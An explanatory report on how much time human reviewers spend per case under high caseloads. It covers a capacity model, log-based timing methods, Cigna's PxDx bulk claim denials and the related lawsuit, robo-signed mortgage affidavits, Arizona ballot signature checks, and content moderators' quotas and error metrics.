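# Time per Case in High-Volume Human Review: Quotas, Speed and What a Review Is Worth

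## What does it mean to review a case in seconds, and how is the time measured?

Many organisations have a person check a proposed decision before it takes effect. An insurance company's doctor signs a denial that a computer has generated, a content moderator decides whether a reported post stays online, and a patent examiner decides whether an invention is new. In all three jobs, cases arrive in a queue, and a person examines each one and either changes the decision or lets it stand. Review means this examination by someone with the power to change the decision, before or after it takes effect.

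Laws and company policies often rely on human review as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume. When the number of cases grows faster than the number of reviewers, each case gets less time, and in some systems it now gets only seconds.

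Reading speed gives a rough idea of what a reviewer can do in a few seconds. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average rate, a reviewer can read about 40 words in ten seconds and needs about two minutes for a 500-word case file. Scanning a page for a particular word is faster, at 650 words a minute according to an older estimate that Brysbaert cites. A few seconds may therefore be enough to check that a form is signed or to recognise what a photograph shows, but not to read a medical history.

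*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, reserves "substantive review" for the active questioning of evidence, uncertainty and reasoning, and distinguishes it from formal sign-off and ceremonial review. It also notes repeated warnings in the literature that overloaded reviewers slide into ceremonial sign-off. All three can leave the same record, an approval with a name on it, so outsiders often look at how long a review took to judge which kind it was.

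### The capacity condition

Naito states the basic constraint as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that arrive for review in a period. L is the reviewer time one case needs at the depth the institution requires, which may be more than the time it gets. C is the reviewer time available in the period at that depth.

An office that receives 1,000 cases a day, each needing six minutes, has a load of 100 hours a day. Twenty reviewers who each spend five hours a day on cases supply exactly enough time. If the number of cases doubles to 2,000, the load rises to 200 hours, and the same reviewers, working the same hours, can no longer give every case six minutes each day.

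| What gives way | Result in the example | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| The queue grows | 1,000 more cases wait each day; after 20 working days a new case faces a 20-day wait | Applicants |
| The office adds staff | 20 more reviewers | Whoever pays the salaries |
| Reviewers skip cases | 1,000 cases a day pass without review | Anyone who compares cases with reviews |
| Time per case falls | Three minutes instead of six | Possibly nobody |

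The last response is the easiest to adopt because nobody has to decide on it, and the office still reports 2,000 cases received and 2,000 reviewed. A manager can also reduce V directly. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation* notes that platforms can change the volume of posts flagged for review by raising or lowering the threshold for a review. A higher threshold reduces V because the cases below it are skipped by rule.

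Naito also explains why an office may not notice the damage. Suppose that 2% of cases are wrong and that reviewers with six minutes per case catch 80% of those. Of 1,000 cases, 20 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 16 and miss four. If they instead review 2,000 cases at three minutes each and catch only half of the wrong ones, they catch 20 and miss 20. The office sees the number of errors caught rise from 16 to 20, which looks like slightly better work, but five times as many errors get through. The detection rates here are invented, but the pattern follows whenever volume rises and the detection rate falls far enough.

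Hiring helps only for a limited time if the caseload keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. In Naito's model, a single increase in capacity by a factor k, with capacity otherwise flat, postpones overload by ln(k) / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the caseload's yearly growth rate. At 30% growth, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years. The argument applies to institutions that anyone may send cases to, such as patent offices and courts. A hospital that controls its own intake may well keep up with its caseload.

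Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. L is hard to determine, though the multiplication is not in doubt. It differs between cases, since a patent application with fifty claims takes far longer to examine than one with three. It also covers several kinds of work, because a reviewer has to identify the kind of statement, judge it, and act on the judgment, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. An office also can't use the inequality to work out how quickly accuracy drops once the time per case falls below L. For that it needs the speed-accuracy curve, which has to come from experiments.

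### Describing what a reviewer achieves

An email spam folder illustrates the basic measures. Suppose a filter has moved 200 messages into the folder, and four of them are genuine. The base rate of errors, meaning the share of cases reaching the reviewer that were wrongly decided, is 2%. The owner skims the folder and rescues three of the four, a detection rate of 75%. The owner also moves two of the 196 spam messages to the inbox, a false alarm rate of about 1%. Messages left in the folder are deleted after 30 days, so deletion is the default outcome, the decision that stands if the reviewer finds nothing.

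Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. The owner who checked the folder got the right result for 197 of 200 messages, or 98.5%. An owner who never opened it would have got 196 right, or 98%, and lost every genuine message. TSPA defines error rate as the percentage of all decisions that are incorrect, and notes that quality teams regularly break it down by type of error.

In content moderation, "false positive" usually means a harmless post that the platform took down. A moderator who confirms a mistaken automatic removal has produced a false positive by that definition, but has missed an error if we are measuring the review itself. Who is harmed by a missed error depends on the default outcome. If the reviewer has no time to look, the software's wrong proposals stand, whether they are denials or approvals.

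### What logs record

Most figures for time per case start from an event log, which records each action on a computer system and when it happened. Handling time is the logged interval between a case opening on a reviewer's screen and the decision. TSPA calls this review time and distinguishes it from response time, which runs from a user's report to the decision and is usually mostly time spent in a queue. For example, a post may wait nine hours and then be reviewed in twenty seconds. TSPA also warns that platforms use the same names for different measures, so a published time is hard to interpret without its definition.

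A case can be open while no one is reading it. Analysts try to correct for this by deducting inactive time, so they have to choose how long a pause may last before the clock stops. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) examined 102 studies of how clinicians use medical record systems. Epic, a large vendor of such systems, stops the clock after five seconds without activity, while some researchers allowed 30 seconds, 90 seconds or as much as five minutes.

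The choice of inactivity cutoff can determine the result. If a doctor reads a long note for three minutes without touching the mouse, the five-second rule counts almost none of that time. A five-minute rule counts all of it, but would also count three minutes spent fetching coffee. Only eight of the 102 articles reported the results of any validation of their measures. Large samples do not solve the problem. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* covered 200,081 US physicians but timed all of them by the five-second rule.

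An audit of American patent examiners shows how much the method of measuring time can matter. In *OIG Analysis of Patent Examiners' Time and Attendance* (2016), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General compared the hours that about 8,100 examiners claimed over nine months with building, network and computer records. It resolved most doubts in the examiners' favour. For example, it counted any connection to the patent office's network as work, although a connection could stay open for 24 hours "without so much as moving a mouse". Even so, it found no support in the records for 137,622 claimed hours, or 1.6% of the total.

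During those months, 453 of the examiners switched to home routers that gave the office a fuller record of when they logged on, locked their screens and logged off. In the month after the switch, their unsupported time rose by an average of 16 minutes a day. The simplest explanation is that their habits stayed the same and the measurement improved. In its reply, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) stressed that the audit compared large sets of computer records and did not focus on individual employees. This does limit what the audit can show about a particular examiner.

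### Quotas, division and testimony

A quota implies a time per case, and in patent examination that time is unusually explicit. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the example of an examiner who may get 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one about satellite communication. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for the fishing lure application.

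These figures are allowances, and the actual time can be longer or shorter. In 2007 GAO reported that 70% of examiners had worked unpaid overtime in the past year to meet their production goals, and FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a later GAO survey with a similar share. Those examiners spent more time than the allowance, while examiners who claimed hours they did not work spent less. Allowances are more useful for comparing examiners who are given more or less time than for estimating how long anyone spent on a given application.

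Outsiders who have neither logs nor quotas often estimate time per case by dividing hours by cases. To do this, they need to know the number of reviewers. An organisation that decides 1,000 cases an hour spends 3.6 seconds on each if one person does the work, and six minutes if a hundred people do. The hours also need checking. A reviewer who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour shift appears to spend 72 seconds on each, but the figure is 54 seconds if meetings and breaks take up two of those hours. The case count needs checking too, because it may include cases that no person reviewed. TSPA's measure of "closes" covers both manual reviews and automated decisions, so dividing moderators' hours by closes makes the moderators look faster than they are.

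Reviewers can also report how long they take, but people are poor at estimating this. In *Measuring reading time*, schoolchildren estimated that they read for 6.26 hours a week, while a mobile app logged 2.11. The two measures still correlated moderately (r = 0.45), so children who reported more reading tended to have more logged time. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports of screen time came within 5% of the logged figure. It also cites work in which people underestimated their total phone use and overestimated their time on social media, so no single correction works. Written diaries are the usual standard for timing longer tasks, but *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* notes that people distort and forget things in diaries too.

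None of these studies timed reviewers at work, and a reviewer describing a former employer may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down what happened there. Testimony is more reliable on how the work was done, such as whether anyone opened the files, than on how many seconds each case took.

Some of the most striking figures come from an organisation's internal records, made public through leaks or through court discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Staff usually made these records before any dispute began, which gives them an advantage over memory. But the records often come from a party with a case to make, and they come without their context. The average of 1.2 seconds per denied claim at the insurer Cigna, for example, comes from company documents that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum. Cigna did not answer detailed questions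 about the numbers, so the reporters relied on former Cigna doctors to establish what one column of case counts in a company spreadsheet represented.

### Averages and batches

Even an accurate average can be far from the time spent on any individual case. If a reviewer dismisses 90 cases in two seconds each and studies ten for five minutes each, the average is about 32 seconds. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports a less extreme real example. Primary care doctors kept some alerts on their screens for an average of 26 seconds, but the median was 15, because a few long viewings raised the average.

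Researchers who study test-taking face the same problem and look at the whole distribution of times. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* describes the usual assumption that response times come from two separate groups, rapid responses and real attempts at a solution, divided by a threshold. Three seconds is a common rule of thumb, though the right value depends on how long the question takes to read. As *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* notes, computerised tests collect these times automatically, so researchers can classify every response. An organisation with handling-time logs could do the same and report the share of its decisions that took less time than a threshold.

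Even this method fails for batch sign-off, in which one action approves many cases at once. If a single click approves fifty cases, dividing the logged interval by fifty gives the same fraction of a second whether the reviewer read all fifty earlier on another screen or read none. Records of which files the reviewer opened are more informative. Certified medical record systems in the United States must log everyone who views any part of a patient's record, and *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* drew on such data for 616 alerts. Doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 208 cases, about a third. In the others they may have known the patient already or looked later, so one unopened file proves little about one decision, though thousands of approvals with unopened files would be much harder to explain that way.

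## How fast are insurance denials, court affidavits and ballot signatures signed off in bulk?

The best-documented case of batch sign-off is at Cigna, a US health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. For more than a decade, it has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to pick out bills it may refuse to pay. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The dispute over PxDx is about whether signing a batch of denials counts as that review.

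### How PxDx worked

Cigna drew up a list that paired certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it considered them acceptable. After a patient had a test, the clinic billed Cigna using one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software compared the codes with the list. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. Otherwise, the software sent the claim to a medical director, who signed denials electronically in batches. The patient then received a letter saying that the test was not medically necessary.

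Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records at this stage. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. He also said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, a competitor. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses one.

Cigna designed the system this way to save money. An ordinary medical denial passed through data entry, a nurse and a medical director, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without review. In a 2014 presentation, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna was then paying every claim for the test, and officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per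 denial, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the denials would have saved money only if doctors did not examine them one by one.

Adding the test to the list also meant that, by default, patients whose diagnosis was not on it had to pay a bill that Cigna used to pay. Nobody opened these patients' files before or after the change.

### The figures

Cigna documents record more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, or about a third of one doctor's working time in that period. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

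| Pace | Seconds per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The former doctor's account | 0.2 | 17 |
| Average in the company documents | 1.2 | 100 |
| Enough time to read about 40 words | 10 | 833 |
| Five minutes per claim | 300 | 25,000 |

The figures in the first two rows differ by a factor of six, but they may be compatible. The doctor described only the clicking, and the average may include time spent opening each batch. ProPublica does not explain how the company's average was calculated.

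One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in two months. If the company total covers the same period, these three doctors signed most of the denials. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the busiest of the three spent about 40 hours on PxDx, or roughly an hour per working day. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken that doctor about 10,000 hours. Muney acknowledged that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and called it inefficient.

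At ordinary reading speed, 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words. If all the claims in a batch paired the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor could still do something useful by reading the coverage policy once, deciding that the pairing was unacceptable, and signing fifty denials on that basis. But the doctor would be reviewing the rule, and could not identify a patient whose history made the test necessary. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

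### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also stressed that the check happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays but does not prevent anyone from getting care. Former employees said the procedures on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

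Cigna gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. Its lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They also quoted ProPublica's remark that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny", although that remark comes from the article's summary of Muney's views.

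A very short review would be easier to defend if PxDx only checked codes. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, also automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but their system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna, however, wrote to patients that their tests were medically unnecessary. A mismatch can mean that the clinic entered the wrong code, that the patient did not need the test, or that the list left out a legitimate reason for it. A doctor who sees only the codes often cannot tell which.

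### What appeals can and cannot show

Discussions of PxDx often cite a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials, but ProPublica's article does not contain that figure. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found a similar rate of 81.7% for 2023 in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, but those appeals concerned approval before treatment.

Even if the 80% figure does apply to PxDx, the overall error rate is almost unknown because so few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and Cigna would reverse 12,000 of the denials. If every appeal was decided correctly, those 12,000 mistakes would be 4% of all denials. Nobody would have looked again at the other 285,000, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of those were also wrong.

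The appeal rate may be even lower. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cited federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the plaintiffs suing Cigna, who use the same percentage for its policyholders. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals.

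The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, because people with a strong case or a large bill have more reason to appeal. Their reversal rate therefore probably overstates the rate of mistakes among everyone else. Some reversals also depend on new information. Cigna says its directors would overturn a denial if the patient or clinic showed on appeal that the test was necessary. The first decision may still have been reasonable given the codes on the bill.

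An appeal can also uphold a wrong denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. A high reversal rate would be good evidence that reviewing the file often changes the decision for patients who appeal. To learn how many of the denials that weren't appealed were wrong, someone would have to review the files for a random sample of them.

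### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised that a medical director would make decisions but left them to PxDx. The most important ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so Judge Dale Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

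Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used the system and approved the denials. Drozd held that Cigna's reading of the plan, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. The patients could therefore pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. This part of the reasoning does not depend on how many seconds a doctor took.

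Speed did matter to a second claim, under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or a competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm. He treated the short time as a sign that the software had made the decision, and did not suggest that any particular number of seconds would have been lawful.

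ERISA overrides many state laws but exempts those that regulate insurance. Drozd found that the California statute qualifies for this exemption because it changes what insurers may sell. Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in return for having software determine medical necessity. He added that review by a clinician makes insurers more likely to pay claims, though he based this on the patients' allegation that PxDx let Cigna refuse claims it had previously paid.

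Cigna also won several points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost their other claims too because they could not show that they had received a bulk denial. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the coverage policy, and that there were no such letters for these three. They offered no evidence to dispute this.

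In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

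For now, if the facts are as the patients allege, a bulk signature does not satisfy a promise of review by a medical director. If Cigna can prove that its doctors considered the codes and the policy for each claim, the court will face the harder question of how much of a patient's situation a doctor must look at before the decision is the doctor's own.

### State laws on individual review

Several states have since written more specific rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which would be hard for a doctor who sees only two codes.

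Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. A weaker Nebraska law, in force since January 2026, bars only the use of an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial.

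None of these four laws sets a minimum review time. Insurers face deadlines for their decisions, but these limit how long patients wait and don't give reviewers more time. A medical director in Arizona could open each claim separately, glance at it for three seconds and record an individual review. To show that the director had not exercised independent judgment, a regulator would need evidence such as handling times or records of which files the director opened.

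### Mortgage affidavits

American courts received many affidavits signed in bulk after the financial crisis of 2008. In about half the states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. In 2010 the public learned that employees of large mortgage companies were signing thousands of these a month without knowing much of what they swore to, a practice known as robo-signing.

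The head of a document team at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he spent 160 hours a month doing nothing else, each document took just under a minute, nearly fifty times the average time per case in Cigna's documents. In a Maine case, *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, he said that he checked the amounts owed but did not read the rest of the affidavit or check its attachments. He also did not sign in front of the notary, although the document stated that he had.

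The trial judge set aside an earlier ruling in the lender's favour, found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith, and awarded the homeowner legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld the decision in 2011. The fault was that the signer falsely claimed to know the facts in the affidavit. A minute might have been enough to check a few figures, and an affidavit limited to that check would have been truthful, though perhaps too weak to prove the debt.

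In 2012 GMAC's parent company and four other mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and many other complaints. The settlement required people who sign affidavits to have reviewed reliable evidence themselves. It did not set a minimum time per affidavit, but it banned volume-based pay that encourages employees to put speed ahead of care.

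### Ballot signatures in Arizona

Speed was the main complaint in *Lake v. Hobbs*. Kari Lake lost the 2022 election for governor of Arizona to Katie Hobbs and challenged the result, partly over early ballots in Maricopa County, where voters sign the envelope and election workers compare the signature with earlier ones on file. A worker who sees a problem passes the envelope to a second level of review. If nobody finds a problem, the county counts the ballot, so hurried review favours acceptance, whereas at Cigna it favoured denial.

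An expert for Lake analysed the county's logs and testified that workers had compared about 274,000 signatures in less than three seconds each, including about 70,000 in less than two. Lake argued that nobody could compare signatures that fast, and that the county had therefore not done the verification the law requires.

Judge Peter Thompson rejected Lake's claim in May 2023, after a three-day trial. Arizona law required officials to compare the signatures but set no minimum time, and Thompson declined to add one. He also found that a signature with consistent features may need only a brief look. Lake had set out to prove that no verification took place, which is harder than proving that it was done badly, and workers she called as witnesses had described doing it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

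Thompson found neither unlawful speed nor a false statement of knowledge. His reasoning is plausible for signatures, since a person can recognise a familiar shape in a second or two. It applies poorly to insurance claims, where the relevant facts may be in a medical record that takes minutes to read. Nobody could tell from the logs how many of the quick approvals were mistaken. To find out, someone would have had to compare a sample of those signatures again without time pressure.

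## How long do content moderators get for each post?

Content moderators get roughly 15 to 50 seconds per post, according to published figures. Cigna's doctors averaged far less time per case, but they were confirming denials that software had already prepared. A moderator has to work out which of many rules a post might break, often without seeing the conversation around it.

### From flag to decision

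A post enters the review queue when a user reports it or when a classifier (software that estimates whether a post breaks the rules) flags it. According to *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of such queues, a reviewer can mark the post as harmless, pass it to a colleague, or act against it, such as by removing it. The reviewer works from the platform's rulebook, which is long and changes often.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes two ways platforms can save reviewers' time. Software can group near-identical posts so that one decision covers every copy, and it can estimate where in a video the violation occurs so reviewers don't have to watch all of it. Grouping is a form of batch sign-off, but the posts are similar enough that one careful review can serve for all of them. However, a mistake also applies to every copy. Skipping to the suspect part of a video can save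 minutes, but the reviewer may miss an introduction that shows the clip comes from a news report.

### The pace in India and Kenya

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) is the most detailed recent account of the work. It draws on in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India and on observation by screen-sharing of moderators at work. The moderators assessed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

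Content moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift and had 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). The two figures are consistent, since eight hours without a break would allow 19 seconds per item, and an hour and a half of breaks would reduce that to just under 16.

Moderators in Kenya have reported a limit of 50 seconds per item. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) works out the cost of reviewing tweets using an estimate by Barrett that falls between the two.

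| Source of the figure | Items per eight-hour shift | Seconds per item | Words an average reader can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India | 1,500 | 19 | 76 |
| Barrett's estimate | 600 to 800 | 36 to 48 | 143 to 190 |
| Limit reported in Kenya | 576, if every item takes the full time | 50 | 198 |

A daily target gives moderators more flexibility than a limit per item. A moderator with a target of 1,500 posts a day can spend two minutes on a difficult one, but then has to make up about 100 seconds elsewhere, for example by deciding ten other posts in nine seconds each. A strict 50-second limit rules this out, so a moderator could not watch all of a three-minute video, however quickly the other cases went.

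These figures were either given in testimony or calculated by division; none comes from published logs. Separate fieldwork in India broadly supports them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, describes workers who have targets for both quality and quantity and often have to decide within a few seconds.

### How the number of clicks affects decisions

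Moderators can often down-rank a post instead of removing it, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. For *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas watched a moderator who needed four steps to down-rank a post, but two to remove one or end a live stream. She told them she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

She skipped posts that the system had marked for down-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. According to the university's account, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts completely. Both errors have the same cause, and in both cases the post doesn't get the treatment the rules call for. Which error occurs probably depends on whether the moderator is free to skip a case.

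The same pressure affects which posts moderators review first. Moderators chose the posts they could assess quickly and left the complicated ones in the queue. A platform that measured only throughput would consider the shift productive, even though the remaining posts would be harder, on average, than those that had arrived.

Software can also in effect make the decision. One moderator's supervisor had told her to make sure no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile, and the researchers saw her delete them without considering the context. The result was the same as if the software had deleted the words itself. Over time, moderators also reduced the rulebook to a short private list of clear violations that they could remember and apply quickly.

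Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many wrong decisions they cause. A platform could fairly easily test the effect of the clicks by giving half of its moderators an interface in which every action takes the same number of steps, and seeing whether down-ranking becomes more common. Chatterjee and her co-authors recommend such an interface for all moderators.

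### What an accuracy score measures

The moderators in India also had to be at least 95% accurate. At 1,500 items a shift, that still allows 75 mistakes a day.

Such a score is typically the share of a moderator's decisions, in a sample, that a second reviewer agrees with. A small sample makes it unreliable. If a moderator is right 95% of the time and the second reviewer checks 50 decisions a week, the sample will by chance contain at least three mistakes in about 46% of weeks, which gives a score of 94% or lower. Where pay or employment depends on the score, moderators have good reason to avoid posts that a colleague might judge differently.

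People disagree about hate speech in particular. The annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore assumed three reviewers per tweet at 36 seconds each, or 108 seconds in total. That is more than five times what the moderators in India got for an item of any kind. Most posts in a moderator's queue are probably easier to judge, so a score of 95% across all posts is possible, but it would be little evidence of how well the moderator judges the difficult ones.

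This kind of score measures how often a moderator's decisions match the current reading of the rulebook. If the second reviewer had received the same instruction about yellow words, deleting a harmless joke would count as correct. An employer can also test moderators with seeded cases, which it has already decided, but it decides them under the same rules.

Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content, meaning how common it is on its platforms, by having people label samples, so the estimate can change when reviewers label differently. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and the company attributed this largely to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. It gave the same explanation in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) for a rise in the measured prevalence of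 nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If Meta is right, the posts changed much less than the labels did. A moderator who kept making the same decisions through such a change could get a lower accuracy score.

### Error rates in the transparency reports

Meta publishes a measure called precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the posts the company acted against, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. By the middle of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

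Precision leaves out the harmful posts that Meta never removed. It also combines decisions by software with decisions by people, so it can't show how often a moderator is wrong.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more. Under common templates, first used for the second half of 2025, very large platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Recall is the share of violating posts that the software caught, which is a detection rate. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms, including these:

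| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy figure is as uninformative as the spam folder's. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and remove about 22 harmless posts, yet still be 99.95% accurate.

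The platforms do not seem to have calculated recall in the same way. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap too wide to be a plausible difference in performance. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, and according to Global Dating Insights, its systems acted on the same percentage of all violating content without human review in that half-year. The match may be a coincidence, but more likely TikTok divided the posts its software removed by all the posts that anyone removed. In that case, a harmful post that nobody noticed would not count as a miss.

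TikTok's accuracy figure also changed, from 99.2% for the first half of 2025 (*Digital Services Act*, 2025) to 91.8% for the second half, which was reported under the new template. The software's error rate is unlikely to have risen tenfold in six months. In an earlier report, TikTok (2023) judged its automated removals by the outcomes of users' appeals. If it still did so in early 2025, every wrong removal that the user did not appeal would have raised the score.

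As at Cigna, appeals don't show how many of the decisions that users left alone were wrong. In the second half of 2024, TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items in the EU after users objected (The Star, *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe*, 2025). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved (eucrim, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*), but very few do. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026), while eight large platforms filed 630 million records of moderation decisions with the EU in just six months.

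Those records are also a poor guide to how much content people review. Trujillo and his co-authors found that X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked none of their decisions in the EU database as fully automated.

### Harder cases and fewer moderators

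TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Over roughly the same period, its EU users grew from 159 million to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator doubled from about 25,000 to 51,000.

This does not necessarily mean that each moderator had less time per post. Software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals in the first half of 2026. The remaining six million or so come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators almost certainly review far more posts than that, because they also look at posts they leave up. Without a count of those posts, the time per case cannot be calculated from the staffing figures.

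Meta is making a similar change. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June 2026. For some types of content, Meta aimed to hand over more than 90% of the work to AI by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). Meta had said in 2025 that people would concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult cases. *Inside content moderation* (HIIG, 2025) summarises research that likewise finds the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing.

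Quotas need to change when the posts left for moderators are harder. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 posts need ten seconds each and the other 100 need 100 seconds. The average is 19 seconds, about what the moderators in India get. If software takes over the 900 easy posts, the average time needed rises to 100 seconds, and a quota that still allows 19 gives moderators less than a fifth of the time they need. Staffing also needs to be based on hours of work. Moderators would review 90% fewer posts, but the work would still take 53% of the original hours, so a company that cut its moderators by 90% would have far too few.

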